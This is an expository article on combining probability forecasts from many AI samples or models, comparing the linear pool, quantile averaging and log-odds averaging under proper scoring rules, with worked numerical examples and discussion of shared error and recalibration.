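# How to combine uncertainty estimates from many AI samples or models

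## What is being combined and how the result is judged

Forecast combination, or opinion pooling, means turning several forecasts of the same thing into one. In the best-known early case, Francis Galton visited a competition in 1906 for guessing the weight of an ox and found that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the true weight. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) retell this story in *Forecast combinations*. They credit a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger with popularizing forecast combination, and consider it well established that combined forecasts are more accurate on average than the individual forecasts that go into them.

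Language models have made this problem common. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A user who asks twenty times needs a single answer and an estimate of how uncertain it is. Often the user has little besides that estimate for deciding whether to act on the answer, check it first or ignore it. If the pooled probability is 0.95 when the evidence supports only 0.7, the user may skip a check that would have caught a mistake.

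### Sources and forms of forecasts

The easiest way to get many forecasts is to sample one model repeatedly. The samples share the same training and prompt, so they differ only by chance. Asking several different models takes more effort but adds different training and perhaps different blind spots. In a debate, several models (or several copies of one) answer, read each other's answers and revise, often over more than one round. Their final forecasts are not separate, because each participant has seen the others' answers.

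Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tried all of these on Fermi problems, questions about quantities that people can only estimate. Fifteen open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) answered in teams of 2 to 30. Teammates had no contact in the first round, so a team of thirty copies of one model gave thirty samples from it. In two further rounds, teammates saw each other's answers and could change their own.

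Forecasts come in a few formats. For a yes/no question, a forecast is a single probability. For a quantity, it can be an interval with a stated level. For example, a central 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving a 10% chance on each side. The most complete format is a distribution, usually given as a cumulative distribution function $F$, where $F(x)$ is the probability that the quantity is at most $x$. A list of quantiles (the 5th percentile, the 10th and so on) summarizes the distribution.

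Quantiles are popular because they work whatever the range of the answer. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects epidemic forecasts from many research groups, asks each group for 23 quantiles (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*). The AI forecasting systems in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) output seven, enough for a median and central intervals at 50%, 80% and 90%.

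Often a model returns only a single number. Wang and colleagues point out that such forecasts, without any measure of uncertainty, are not enough for making decisions. Much of the trouble with AI samples comes from asking the model many times and treating the scatter of the numbers as the missing distribution.

### The pooling rules

A pooling rule is a formula that turns several forecasts of the same thing into one. These are the main ones:

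- The linear pool averages the stated probabilities or, for quantities, the cumulative distribution functions at each value. Another name for it is probability averaging.
- Quantile averaging takes the values that the forecasts give for the same quantile, such as all the 90th percentiles, and averages those.
- The log-odds mean averages the logarithms of $p/(1-p)$ and turns the result back into a probability.
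- Extremizing moves a pooled probability away from 0.5, or away from the base rate (the usual frequency of such events), and shrinking moves it towards them.
- Platt scaling is a correction fitted on past outcomes, which multiplies the log-odds by a slope and adds a constant.
- The interval union keeps every value that lies in at least one of the stated intervals, while the envelope is the single interval from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end.

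*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) describes the linear pool as the usual choice. It also explains that any rule for combining forecasts is second best to making a new forecast from all the information behind them, which is rarely possible because forecasters normally share only their conclusions.

Two forecasters who start from even odds might each arrive at a probability of 0.7. If they read the same report, the right pooled answer is 0.7. If they relied on independent pieces of evidence, it is about 0.84. A formula that takes only the two forecasts as input gives the same answer in both cases, so it cannot be right in both.

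### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, gives a simple version in which events with a stated probability of $p$ happen with frequency $p$. For intervals, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. If a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the true value 60% of the time, the forecaster is overconfident, stating less uncertainty than the errors warrant. Coverage of 95% would mean the forecaster is underconfident.

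A useful forecast is sharp as well as calibrated. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, whatever the outcome. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts aren't sharp enough to be much use. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) states the aim that most of the field has adopted, which is to make forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

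Each round of their simulation draws a value $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. A forecaster who knows $\mu$ can give an 80% interval about 2.6 wide. One who ignores $\mu$ and always gives the long-run distribution, which has variance 2, needs an interval about 3.6 wide. Both forecasters are calibrated, but the first is more useful because the interval is narrower.

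In the same simulation, one forecaster hands each task at random to one of three students. One student always centers the forecast too high, another always centers it too low, and the third states too much uncertainty. Every forecast is faulty, yet over 10,000 rounds the standard check, a histogram of where the outcomes fell within the forecast distributions, looked flat, as it should for a perfect forecaster. Faults that offset each other across questions can therefore make forecasts look calibrated, and this could easily happen in a pool of AI models.

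### Scores

A score combines calibration and sharpness in one number per forecast, and these numbers are then averaged over many questions. The scores below are all proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what they believe. Lower scores are better. The influential *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats higher scores as better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the more recent literature uses the opposite convention.

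The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take ten questions, of which seven resolve yes. A forecaster who said 0.7 every time scores $(7 \times 0.09 + 3 \times 0.49)/10 = 0.21$. One who said 0.9 every time scores $(7 \times 0.01 + 3 \times 0.81)/10 = 0.25$, which is exactly what always saying 0.5 would have earned. So the overconfident forecaster had the direction right and got nothing for it. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared differences for "yes" and for "no", so their figures are twice as large as well as negative.)

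It is easy to see why the Brier score is proper. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term is out of the forecaster's hands, and the rest is smallest when $p = q$.

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. On the same ten questions, with natural logarithms, saying 0.7 scores 0.61, saying 0.5 scores 0.69, and saying 0.9 scores 0.76, so the overconfident forecaster now does worse than one who says 0.5 every time. According to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), the log score generally penalizes overconfidence much more harshly than underconfidence. The score is infinite if a forecast gives zero probability to something that then happens. Bracher and colleagues mention that an influenza forecasting challenge capped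 the penalty for this reason, and that the cap made the score improper.

For a whole distribution, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score. At every threshold $x$ the forecast implies a probability that the quantity is at most $x$; the CRPS takes the squared error of that probability and adds it up over all thresholds:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}(x \ge y)\big)^2\,dx,$$

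where $y$ is the true value and $\mathbf{1}(x \ge y)$ is 1 for thresholds at or above it and 0 for the rest. The result is in the units of the quantity itself, and for a bare number it equals the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery give an equivalent form that suits samples well: the average distance of the samples from the truth, minus half the average distance between two samples drawn at random.

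The interval score needs only the two ends of an interval, and lower scores are better. For a central interval with level $1-\alpha$, the score is the width plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the truth falls outside. At the 80% level, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the multiplier is 10. An interval from 40 to 60 scores 20 if the truth is 55 and $20 + 10 \times 5 = 70$ if the truth is 65. A more cautious interval from 30 to 70 scores 40 in both cases. If the truth is 65 one time in five and 55 otherwise, the narrow interval averages 30, which is better than 40. If the truth is 65 half the time, the narrow interval averages 45, so the wider one is better.

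Neither coverage nor width is enough on its own to judge a set of intervals. Gneiting and Raftery compared methods for producing 95% intervals on a simulated series, with 100,000 intervals from each, and all the methods covered the truth almost exactly 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals (3.79 on average) had a worse interval score than intervals from the true distribution (4.00 on average), at 10.64 compared with 9.55. Its average width was low because its intervals shrank to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain.

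When a forecast gives several intervals and a median, the weighted interval score averages the interval scores together with the median's absolute error. With enough intervals, it comes close to the CRPS. Both the COVID-19 hub and *Evolving with Open Worlds* use the weighted interval score.

The choice of score can change which forecast ranks higher. Bracher and colleagues compared a forecast with mean 60 and standard deviation 31 to a sharper one with mean 80 and standard deviation 27, supposing a true count of 190, far above both means. The wider forecast had the better log score (9.37 against 9.69) because it gave the value 190 slightly more probability. The sharper forecast had the better weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9) because it was closer to 190. Anyone who claims that one pooling rule beats another should therefore name the score they used.

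### Shared error and own error

Ten samples can agree and all be wrong. Suppose the true answer is 900 and ten samples from one model all land between 290 and 310. Using their spread as the uncertainty would give an estimate of about 300, give or take 10. That estimate is off by about 600, and the CRPS of the ten samples, taken as a distribution, is also nearly 600. Ninety more samples would make the average more precise, but it would still be about 300.

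Fortuna and Bertalanič put this in a formula. Write the error of sample $k$ on question $j$ as

$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's overall bias across questions, $c_j$ is the extra error that all its samples make on question $j$, and $u_{jk}$ is the error of that one sample. The first two terms are shared error and the last is the sample's own. Let $A$ be the variance of $c_j$ over questions and $B$ the average variance of $u_{jk}$ within a question. If the samples are independent apart from what they share, the average of $N$ of them has an expected squared error of

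$$\mu^2 + A + \frac{B}{N}.$$

Averaging reduces only $B$. Suppose there is no overall bias, $A = 9$ and $B = 1$. One sample then has an expected squared error of 10. Averaging ten samples lowers it to 9.1, and no number of samples lowers it below 9. The spread among the samples estimates $B$, so using it to estimate a single sample's expected squared error would give 1, a tenth of the true value.

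Taking the median or trimmed mean doesn't remove the error that all the answers share, because shifting every answer by the same amount shifts the median and trimmed mean by that amount too. Reducing the shared error requires something from outside the answers, such as a correction learned from questions with known solutions or a change to the models themselves. The size of the shared error in language models has to be measured, and in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests it was most of the total error.

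Which errors are shared depends on which models are in the pool. If every sample from one model makes the same error, that error shows up as disagreement once other models are added, and it can partly cancel. Errors common to all the models stay hidden. Wang and colleagues describe the same limit in ordinary forecasting, where errors cancel when forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth. They say this is rare because forecasters mostly use overlapping information and similar methods. In a debate, the spread of answers is an even worse guide to error, since participants may agree only because they have read each other's answers.

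Weather forecasters faced this problem long before language models existed. They run a simulation several times from slightly different starting conditions and measure how far the runs diverge. Gneiting and Raftery examined 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each made 48 hours ahead from five runs. The typical spread among the runs was 2.13 millibars, while the typical error of their average was 3.30, about one and a half times the spread. Gneiting and Raftery call this gap normal for such systems, because the runs capture only some of the sources of uncertainty.

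They then looked for the factor by which to multiply the spread to get the best score. Under the proper scores they tried, the best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41. Under an improper score, which simply rewards a high probability density at the observed value, it was 0.05, so a forecaster trying to maximize that score would have shrunk the spread of an already overconfident forecast to a twentieth of its size.

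Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, derived a version of the same result in economics. They split forecast errors into common and individual shocks and showed that the uncertainty of the combined forecast equals the disagreement among forecasters plus the variability they expect in future common shocks. Their evidence came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members give whole distributions and so can include that expected variability. Point estimates sampled from a language model can't express the error the samples share, however many are collected, but the model could in principle allow for that error by answering with a wide enough interval or distribution.

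## Theory: averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles

When each model gives a full distribution, there are two ways to average them. On a plot of the cumulative distribution functions, the linear pool averages the heights of the curves at each value, while quantile averaging averages the values at which the curves reach each height. Wang and colleagues therefore call the linear pool vertical averaging and quantile averaging horizontal averaging.

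Write $F_i$ for the cumulative distribution function of forecast $i$ and $Q_i$ for its quantile function, so that $Q_i(0.9)$ is its 90th percentile. With $n$ forecasts and equal weights, the two rules are

$$F_{\text{pool}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n F_i(x), \qquad Q_{\text{avg}}(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n Q_i(u).$$

Suppose three models forecast the same quantity with normal distributions that have means 8, 10 and 12 and a standard deviation of 2. Their probabilities that the quantity is at most 12 are 98%, 84% and 50%, which the linear pool averages to 77%. Quantile averaging instead averages the values at each probability level. The three 95th percentiles are 11.3, 13.3 and 15.3, so the combined 95th percentile is 13.3. Doing the same at every level gives a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2.

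The 90% interval runs from about 5.8 to 14.2 under the linear pool and from about 6.7 to 13.3 under quantile averaging. The relative gap is larger further into the tail, where the chance of a value above 15 is 2.4% under the linear pool and 0.6% under quantile averaging.

To draw a random value from the linear pool, you pick one of the models at random and draw from its distribution. To draw one from the quantile average, you pick a percentile at random, look up the value at that percentile in every forecast, and average the values.

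The format of the forecasts sometimes determines which method to use. A yes/no question has no useful quantiles to average, so only the linear pool applies. If the forecasts are bare numbers, the linear pool is the distribution of those numbers, while quantile averaging returns their mean with no uncertainty. When each forecast is a list of quantiles, quantile averaging is easy, but the linear pool requires filling in the rest of each curve. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, did this for the 23 quantiles of the COVID-19 hub by drawing straight lines between neighboring quantiles. They extended each curve beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles by the gap between the last two quantiles at that end.

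### Equal means and unequal variances

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) showed that the two rules always give the same mean and that quantile averaging gives the lower variance.

The two methods give the same mean. A distribution's mean is the average of its quantile function over all levels from 0 to 1, so averaging the quantile functions also averages the means. Averaging the probabilities is equivalent to picking a model at random and drawing from it, which also gives the average of the means.

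For the variance of the linear pool, let forecast $i$ have mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the means. A draw from a randomly picked model has an expected square equal to the average of $\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2$. Subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ gives

$$\sigma_{\text{pool}}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2.$$

The last term is the disagreement among the forecasts. In the three-normals example it is $(4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 8/3$, so the linear pool has a variance of $4 + 8/3 = 6.67$.

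Quantile averaging has no such term. Its standard deviation is at most the average of the individual standard deviations, because a draw from it is an average of one draw from each forecast, and an average can't vary more than its parts do on average. For normal distributions it equals that average, which here is 2. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) explains that if all the forecasts have the same shape and differ only in location and width, the quantile average has that shape too, so averaging normals gives a normal. It traces the method to the biologist Vincent, who used it in 1912, and some papers still call the method Vincentization.

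The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles depends mostly on whether disagreement between forecasts should count as uncertainty. When the forecasts are identical, both methods return that same distribution, so neither can account for an error that all the samples from one model share.

### Forecasts that lie far apart

Taylor and Meng plot an example with two normal forecasts, which have means of $-0.15$ and $0.15$ and standard deviations of 0.1. The linear pool has two peaks with a dip at 0, while quantile averaging gives a normal distribution with its peak at 0.

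Each of the two forecasts gives a probability of about 14% to the range from $-0.05$ to $0.05$, and so does the linear pool. Quantile averaging gives that range 38%, which is strange because it is nearly three times the probability that either forecast gave.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why the forecasts differ. If half of a model's samples read a weight in the question as pounds and the other half read it as kilograms, the true answer is probably near one of the two peaks, and values between them are unlikely. If two models use the same data, but one's method tends to overestimate and the other's tends to underestimate, the truth is probably somewhere in the middle, and quantile averaging puts the peak in a sensible place. It's impossible to tell which case applies from the two distributions alone, but the models' reasoning might help.

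The linear pool of two equally weighted normals with the same standard deviation has two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. The linear pool of the three normals with means 8, 10 and 12 has a single broad peak.

### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that, for yes/no questions, any weighted average of distinct calibrated probabilities is uncalibrated and not sharp enough.

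The example of two forecasters who each arrive at 0.7 from independent evidence shows how this happens. Suppose each forecaster starts every question at even odds and gets a clue that is right 70% of the time, and the clues are independent given the answer. Each forecaster then says 0.7 or 0.3 and is calibrated. When they disagree, the average is 0.5, which is correct. When both say 0.7, the average is 0.7, but the event happens 84% of the time.

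The general reason takes a few lines. Let $p_i$ be the forecasts, $\bar p$ their average and $Y$ the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If $p_i$ is calibrated, its covariance with $Y$ equals its own variance. The best straight line for predicting $Y$ from $\bar p$ therefore has the slope

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\bar p)}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)}.$$

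A calibrated forecast would have a slope of 1. Averaging reduces variance unless the forecasts always agree, so the denominator is smaller than the numerator and the slope is above 1, which means the average stays too close to the base rate. In the example with the clues, the slope is $0.04/0.0232 = 1.72$, so a pooled forecast that is 0.2 above the base rate should be 0.34 above it.

Gneiting and Ranjan extended the result to whole distributions. Their short proof uses the height of each forecast's cumulative curve at the true value. If a forecast is calibrated, these heights are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so their variance is $1/12$. The linear pool's height is the average of the individual heights. Unless the forecasts are all the same, this average varies less than the individual heights do, so its variance is below $1/12$. The truth then lands near the middle of the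 pooled distribution too often, which means the pool is too wide.

The theorem is less worrying in practice, because forecasts are often overconfident before they are pooled. The same proof shows that a linear pool is never more overconfident, by this measure, than its most overconfident member. Gneiting and Ranjan think the widening from pooling partly explains the linear pool's long record of success.

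### How underconfident: twice the disagreement

In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, Krüger (2026) worked out the size of the effect for kernel scores, a family that includes squared error, the Brier score and the CRPS but not the log score. These scores all follow the distance formula that Gneiting and Raftery give for the CRPS, and differ only in how they measure distance.

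For any such score, let $D$ be the disagreement, which is the average distance between the pool and its members as the score measures it. With squared error, $D$ is the familiar variance of the means. Krüger proves two facts about the linear pool:

- The score that the pool would get on average if its own distribution were right is the corresponding average for its members *plus* $D$.
- The score that the pool actually gets is the average of its members' actual scores *minus* $D$, whatever the outcome.

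Lower scores are better, so disagreement makes the pool more accurate even though it also makes the pool look less certain. If each member's uncertainty matches its errors on average, the pool's score is on average $2D$ better than its own distribution implies.

In the three-normals example with squared error, suppose that the models' stated variance of 4 is right and that disagreement is typically $8/3$. The linear pool has a variance of 6.67, but the squared error of its mean is only $4 - 8/3 = 1.33$. The difference is 5.33, or twice $8/3$. (Three models with independent errors would disagree by exactly this much on average.)

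Quantile averaging has the same mean and therefore the same squared error of 1.33, but its variance is 4, so it is also underconfident, though less so. The quantile average is as wide as a typical single forecast, but its center is more accurate because individual errors cancel. Krüger proves more generally that, under mild conditions and with the CRPS, quantile averaging is still underconfident when the individual forecasts' uncertainty is right on average. It also does not preserve calibration in the stronger sense that someone who sees only the pooled forecast has no reason to adjust it.

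The results change if the individual models are overconfident. In the next table, the stated variance stays at 4 and the typical disagreement stays at $8/3$, while the models' actual errors grow.

| Average squared error of each model | Squared error of the pooled mean | Linear pool (variance 6.67) | Quantile averaging (variance 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | underconfident | underconfident |
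| 6.67 | 4 | underconfident | about right |
| 9.33 | 6.67 | about right | overconfident |
| 12 | 9.33 | overconfident | overconfident |

So quantile averaging has the right width if the models' typical error is about 1.3 times what they state, and the linear pool has the right width if the error is about 1.5 times what they state. Both factors move towards 1 as the models disagree less, so if very overconfident models mostly agree, their combined forecast will be overconfident under either rule.

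An underconfident pool can still be the best forecast available. In Krüger's simulations, the answer is the sum of three quantities plus noise, and each of three forecasters sees one of the quantities. In the simplest version, the forecasters are equally well informed. The expected variance is $25/6$ (about 4.17) for the linear pool and 3.5 for quantile averaging, but the expected squared error is only 2.83, so both are underconfident. Yet both beat a single forecaster, with an average CRPS of 0.96 for the linear pool and 0.95 for quantile averaging, against 1.05. A forecaster who saw all three quantities would score 0.68, so the forecasters could gain much more here by sharing their evidence than by switching between the two averages.

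Equal weights can also make a forecast worse. In another version, one forecaster is about 30% more accurate than the others and scores 1.01 alone, while the equally weighted linear pool scores 1.09 and quantile averaging 1.08. Krüger's theorem guarantees only that the linear pool beats the average score of its members, and Taylor and Meng prove that quantile averaging never does worse than that average under the CRPS. Neither rule is guaranteed to do as well as the best member.

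### Cooke's case against quantile averaging

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, argues that quantile averaging throws away uncertainty that it ought to keep. Part of the argument concerns probability densities. The slope of a quantile function is 1 divided by the density at that quantile, so averaging the quantile functions means averaging these reciprocals:

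$$\frac{1}{f_{\text{avg}}(Q_{\text{avg}}(u))} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{f_i(Q_i(u))}.$$

In other words, the density of the result is the harmonic mean of the individual densities, each taken at its own $u$-quantile. A harmonic mean is usually close to its smallest input. Cooke's example is 0.01 and 0.99, which have an ordinary average of 0.5 and a harmonic mean of 0.0198.

This matters most in the tails. Suppose two normal forecasts both have mean 10, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 5. The linear pool gives about a 0.4% chance of a value above 22. Quantile averaging produces a normal with standard deviation 3, which gives about 0.003%, less than a hundredth as much. If the second model was right about extreme values, quantile averaging greatly understates their probability. Fakoor and colleagues prove, under fairly general conditions, that the tail of a quantile average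 is thinner than the heavier of the two tails, whereas the linear pool keeps the heavier one.

Cooke also points out that the variance of the linear pool is at least the average of the individual variances, which is at least the variance of the quantile average. The variance of the quantile average can be lower than the average variance even when the distributions have the same mean. For example, if a uniform variable and its tenth power are both rescaled to unit variance, averaging their quantiles gives a variance about 17% lower.

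More importantly, the variance of a quantile average doesn't depend on the models' means. If the three models had means of 0, 10 and 20 instead of 8, 10 and 12, the linear pool's variance would rise from 6.67 to about 71, while the quantile average's would stay at 4. Its 90% interval would still be 6.7 to 13.3, even though two of the three models assign very low probability to that range.

Cooke's algebra is correct, but I doubt that the harmonic mean deserves much of the blame.

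In the three-normals example, the three densities are equal at matching quantiles, so their harmonic mean is the same value. The quantile average is narrower than the linear pool in this example only because it leaves out the disagreement among the three means.

Leaving it out is not always wrong. Fakoor and colleagues point out that whether extra sharpness is good depends on how calibrated the forecasts are. It helps in Krüger's simulation, where quantile averaging is still too wide and the linear pool is even wider. Lichtendahl and colleagues add that the shape of the quantile average can make it the better forecast even when the linear pool is already overconfident.

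Cooke's argument remains valid only as a warning about overconfident forecasters whose estimates are far apart. Their disagreement is evidence that their stated uncertainty is too small, and quantile averaging ignores this evidence. The danger is real for human experts, since quantile averaging failed a test of statistical accuracy in 28 of 49 studies in Cooke's own data.

Cooke does accept quantile averaging for interpolation. Suppose experts give distributions for the spread of a pollutant 10 km and 20 km downwind, and we need one for 15 km. The linear pool could be more uncertain about 15 km than the experts are about 20 km, which makes no sense when uncertainty grows with distance. The two distributions describe different quantities, so the gap between them isn't disagreement.

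### Repairs

Several methods adjust the width of a pooled forecast instead of keeping the width that either average gives. Most need past questions with known answers.

The *spread-adjusted linear pool* multiplies the width of every forecast by a factor $c$, keeps its median in place and then takes the linear pool. When $c$ is below 1, the result is narrower than the ordinary linear pool. In the three-normals example, the variance becomes $4c^2 + 8/3$, so it can't fall below $8/3$, or about 2.67. The right variance is 1.33 if the models are calibrated and their errors are independent.

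Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, instead remove the disagreement term with a centered linear pool, which shifts all the forecasts to a common mean before averaging. For the three normals, this gives the same result as quantile averaging. The case for it depends on the individual variances being right on average, so it is a poor choice for overconfident models.

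The *beta-transformed linear pool* is more flexible. It takes the height of the linear pool's curve at each value and passes it through another curve:

$$G(x) = B_{\alpha,\beta}\big(F_{\text{pool}}(x)\big),$$

where $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. When $\alpha = \beta = 1$, nothing changes. Equal values above 1 pull the forecast towards its middle, equal values below 1 spread it out, and unequal values also shift it to one side. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, for example, a height of 0.05 becomes 0.007, so a value that was at the 5th percentile is now below the 1st. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that this method can correct either too much or too little spread, which the plain and spread-adjusted pools can't always do.

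They compared the methods in a simulation with three calibrated forecasters, who each had some shared and some private information. They fitted the parameters on 500 cases and tested the methods on another 500. The fitted values were $c = 0.78$ for the spread-adjusted pool and $\alpha = 1.49$, $\beta = 1.44$ for the beta-transformed pool, and both made the forecast narrower. The typical standard deviation was 1.94 for the linear pool, 1.62 after spread adjustment and 1.57 after the beta transformation. The log score (lower is better) was 1.99 for the best individual, 1.92 for the linear pool and 1.89 for both adjusted pools, so ordinary averaging improved the score more than either adjustment did.

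Trimming changes the pool's width by leaving forecasts out. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl, 2014) proposes dropping the forecasts with the highest and lowest means when the pool is underconfident, and the ones in the middle when it is overconfident. It also describes a version that trims the heights of the curves separately at each value. Dropping the middle forecasts increases the variance without moving the center much. In the three-normals example, removing the outer two leaves a variance of 4, and removing the middle one raises the variance to 8.

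The median is an extreme form of outer trimming. Taylor and Meng show that with an odd number of forecasts, the median curve is the same whether one takes the median vertically (over probabilities), horizontally (over quantiles) or at an angle. The mean of the median curve may differ from the average of the individual forecasts' means.

Quantile averages can be adjusted too. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (Schulz and Lerch, 2022) studies groups of neural networks that differ only in their random starting points and the randomness of training. It lets the weights add up to something other than 1 and adds a constant to the weighted average, with the weights and constant fitted to past outcomes. For the three normals, weights of 0.4 each would give a standard deviation of 2.4 and a mean of 12, and a constant of $-2$ would bring the mean back to 10.

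Taylor and Meng propose a compromise between the two averages. They draw parallel lines that slope downwards at an angle, mark where each line crosses the cumulative curves, and average the crossing points. An angle of 0° (horizontal lines) gives quantile averaging, and 90° (vertical lines) gives the linear pool. The mean is the same at every angle, and the variance at any angle below 90° is lower than that of the linear pool. If the forecasts share the same width and the same symmetric, single-peaked shape, the variance grows steadily with the angle.

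In Taylor and Meng's example with means $-0.15$ and $0.15$, two peaks appear only above about 85°, so most angles give a result that looks more like quantile averaging. The angle also depends on the units of the horizontal axis, so they rescale the axis before choosing an angle. For forecasts of the same shape, no angle helps when the probability average and the quantile average are both too wide or both too narrow. A beta transformation or a fitted quantile average can give a width outside the range between those two averages.

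This is what the main options do to the three normals:

| Rule | Setting | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | none | 5.8 to 14.2 |
| Quantile averaging | none | 6.7 to 13.3 |
| Spread-adjusted linear pool | $c = 0.78$ | 6.3 to 13.7 |
| Beta-transformed linear pool | $\alpha = \beta = 1.5$ | 6.6 to 13.4 |
| Beta-transformed linear pool | $\alpha = \beta = 2$ | 7.1 to 12.9 |
| Outer trimming | drop 8 and 12 | 6.7 to 13.3 |
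| Inner trimming | drop 10 | 5.4 to 14.6 |

A correction fitted on past outcomes works only while the forecasts keep making the same kind of error. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, note that a fixed correction fits the average past error, and so fits badly in any period that differs from the average. They update the correction after each new outcome and replace the beta curve with a more flexible one that can handle errors with several peaks. No such correction can improve the log score by more than the original pool's miscalibration, and a badly chosen one makes the forecast worse. This can happen when someone fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on one version of a language model and keeps them for the next.

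## Theory: averaging log-odds and extremizing

For a yes/no question, averaging the probabilities is not the only option. The odds of an event are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds mean is the probability $p_{\text{pool}}$ that satisfies

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{pool}}}{1-p_{\text{pool}}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Averaging log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 10%, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 30, which is a probability of 3.2%, while the plain mean of the probabilities is 5.5%.

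The two averages are close when the forecasts are moderate. For example, forecasts of 60% and 80% have a plain mean of 70% and a log-odds mean of 71%. The choice matters mainly when some forecasts are near 0 or 1, where a small change in probability can be a large change in odds.

### Which average is right

The usual theoretical argument for averaging log-odds comes from Bayes' rule. New evidence multiplies the odds of an event by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event happens than if it doesn't. Updating therefore adds the log of that ratio to the log-odds. If all the forecasters add the same amount, their mean log-odds changes by that amount too, so the group gets the same result whether it averages its forecasts before or after seeing the evidence.

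The plain mean lacks this property. Suppose the forecasters at 1% and 10% both see a test result that is 90% likely if the event will happen and 10% likely if it won't. The result multiplies their odds by nine, so their forecasts rise to 8.3% and 50%. The log-odds mean is 23% whether the group pools its forecasts before or after updating. The plain mean is 34% if the group pools first and 29% if it updates first.

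The plain mean is still consistent if the weights change with the evidence, because the test result is also evidence about the forecasters. The forecaster who said 10% gave this result an 18% chance, and the one who said 1% gave it 10.8%. Someone who was unsure which of them to trust should now give more weight to the one who said 10%. Weighting the updated forecasts in proportion to 18 and 10.8 gives 34%, the same as averaging first and then updating.

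The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain mean. Suppose one of two experts has weighed all the available evidence and the other knows nothing useful, but you can't tell which is which. If they say 1% and 10%, your probability should be 5.5%. A ticket that pays \$100 if the event happens is worth \$1 if one expert is right and \$10 if the other is, so it is worth \$5.50 on average. Selling it for \$3.20, the price you get by averaging log-odds, would be a mistake.

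The post also shows that the log-odds mean can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. By symmetry, each event should get a third. The log-odds mean gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the forecast for one event depends on whether anybody asked about the other two.

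Readers of the post gave cases that favor averaging log-odds. In one, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and the tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. The plain mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain, while the log-odds mean is about 1 in 20 million. Another reader simulated forecasters who each look at an unfolding situation at a random time. Later forecasters know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts. The log-odds mean did better than the plain mean across a wide range of settings because it gives extreme forecasts more influence.

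An extreme forecast can have unlimited influence on the log-odds mean. Nine forecasts of 50% and one of 1 in a million have a plain mean of 45% and a log-odds mean of 20%. A single forecast of exactly 0 makes the pooled probability 0, whatever the other forecasts are. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, avoided this by replacing forecasts of 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999. Raising the 1-in-a-million forecast to 0.001 would lift the log-odds mean from 20% to 33%, so an arbitrary cap can have a large effect.

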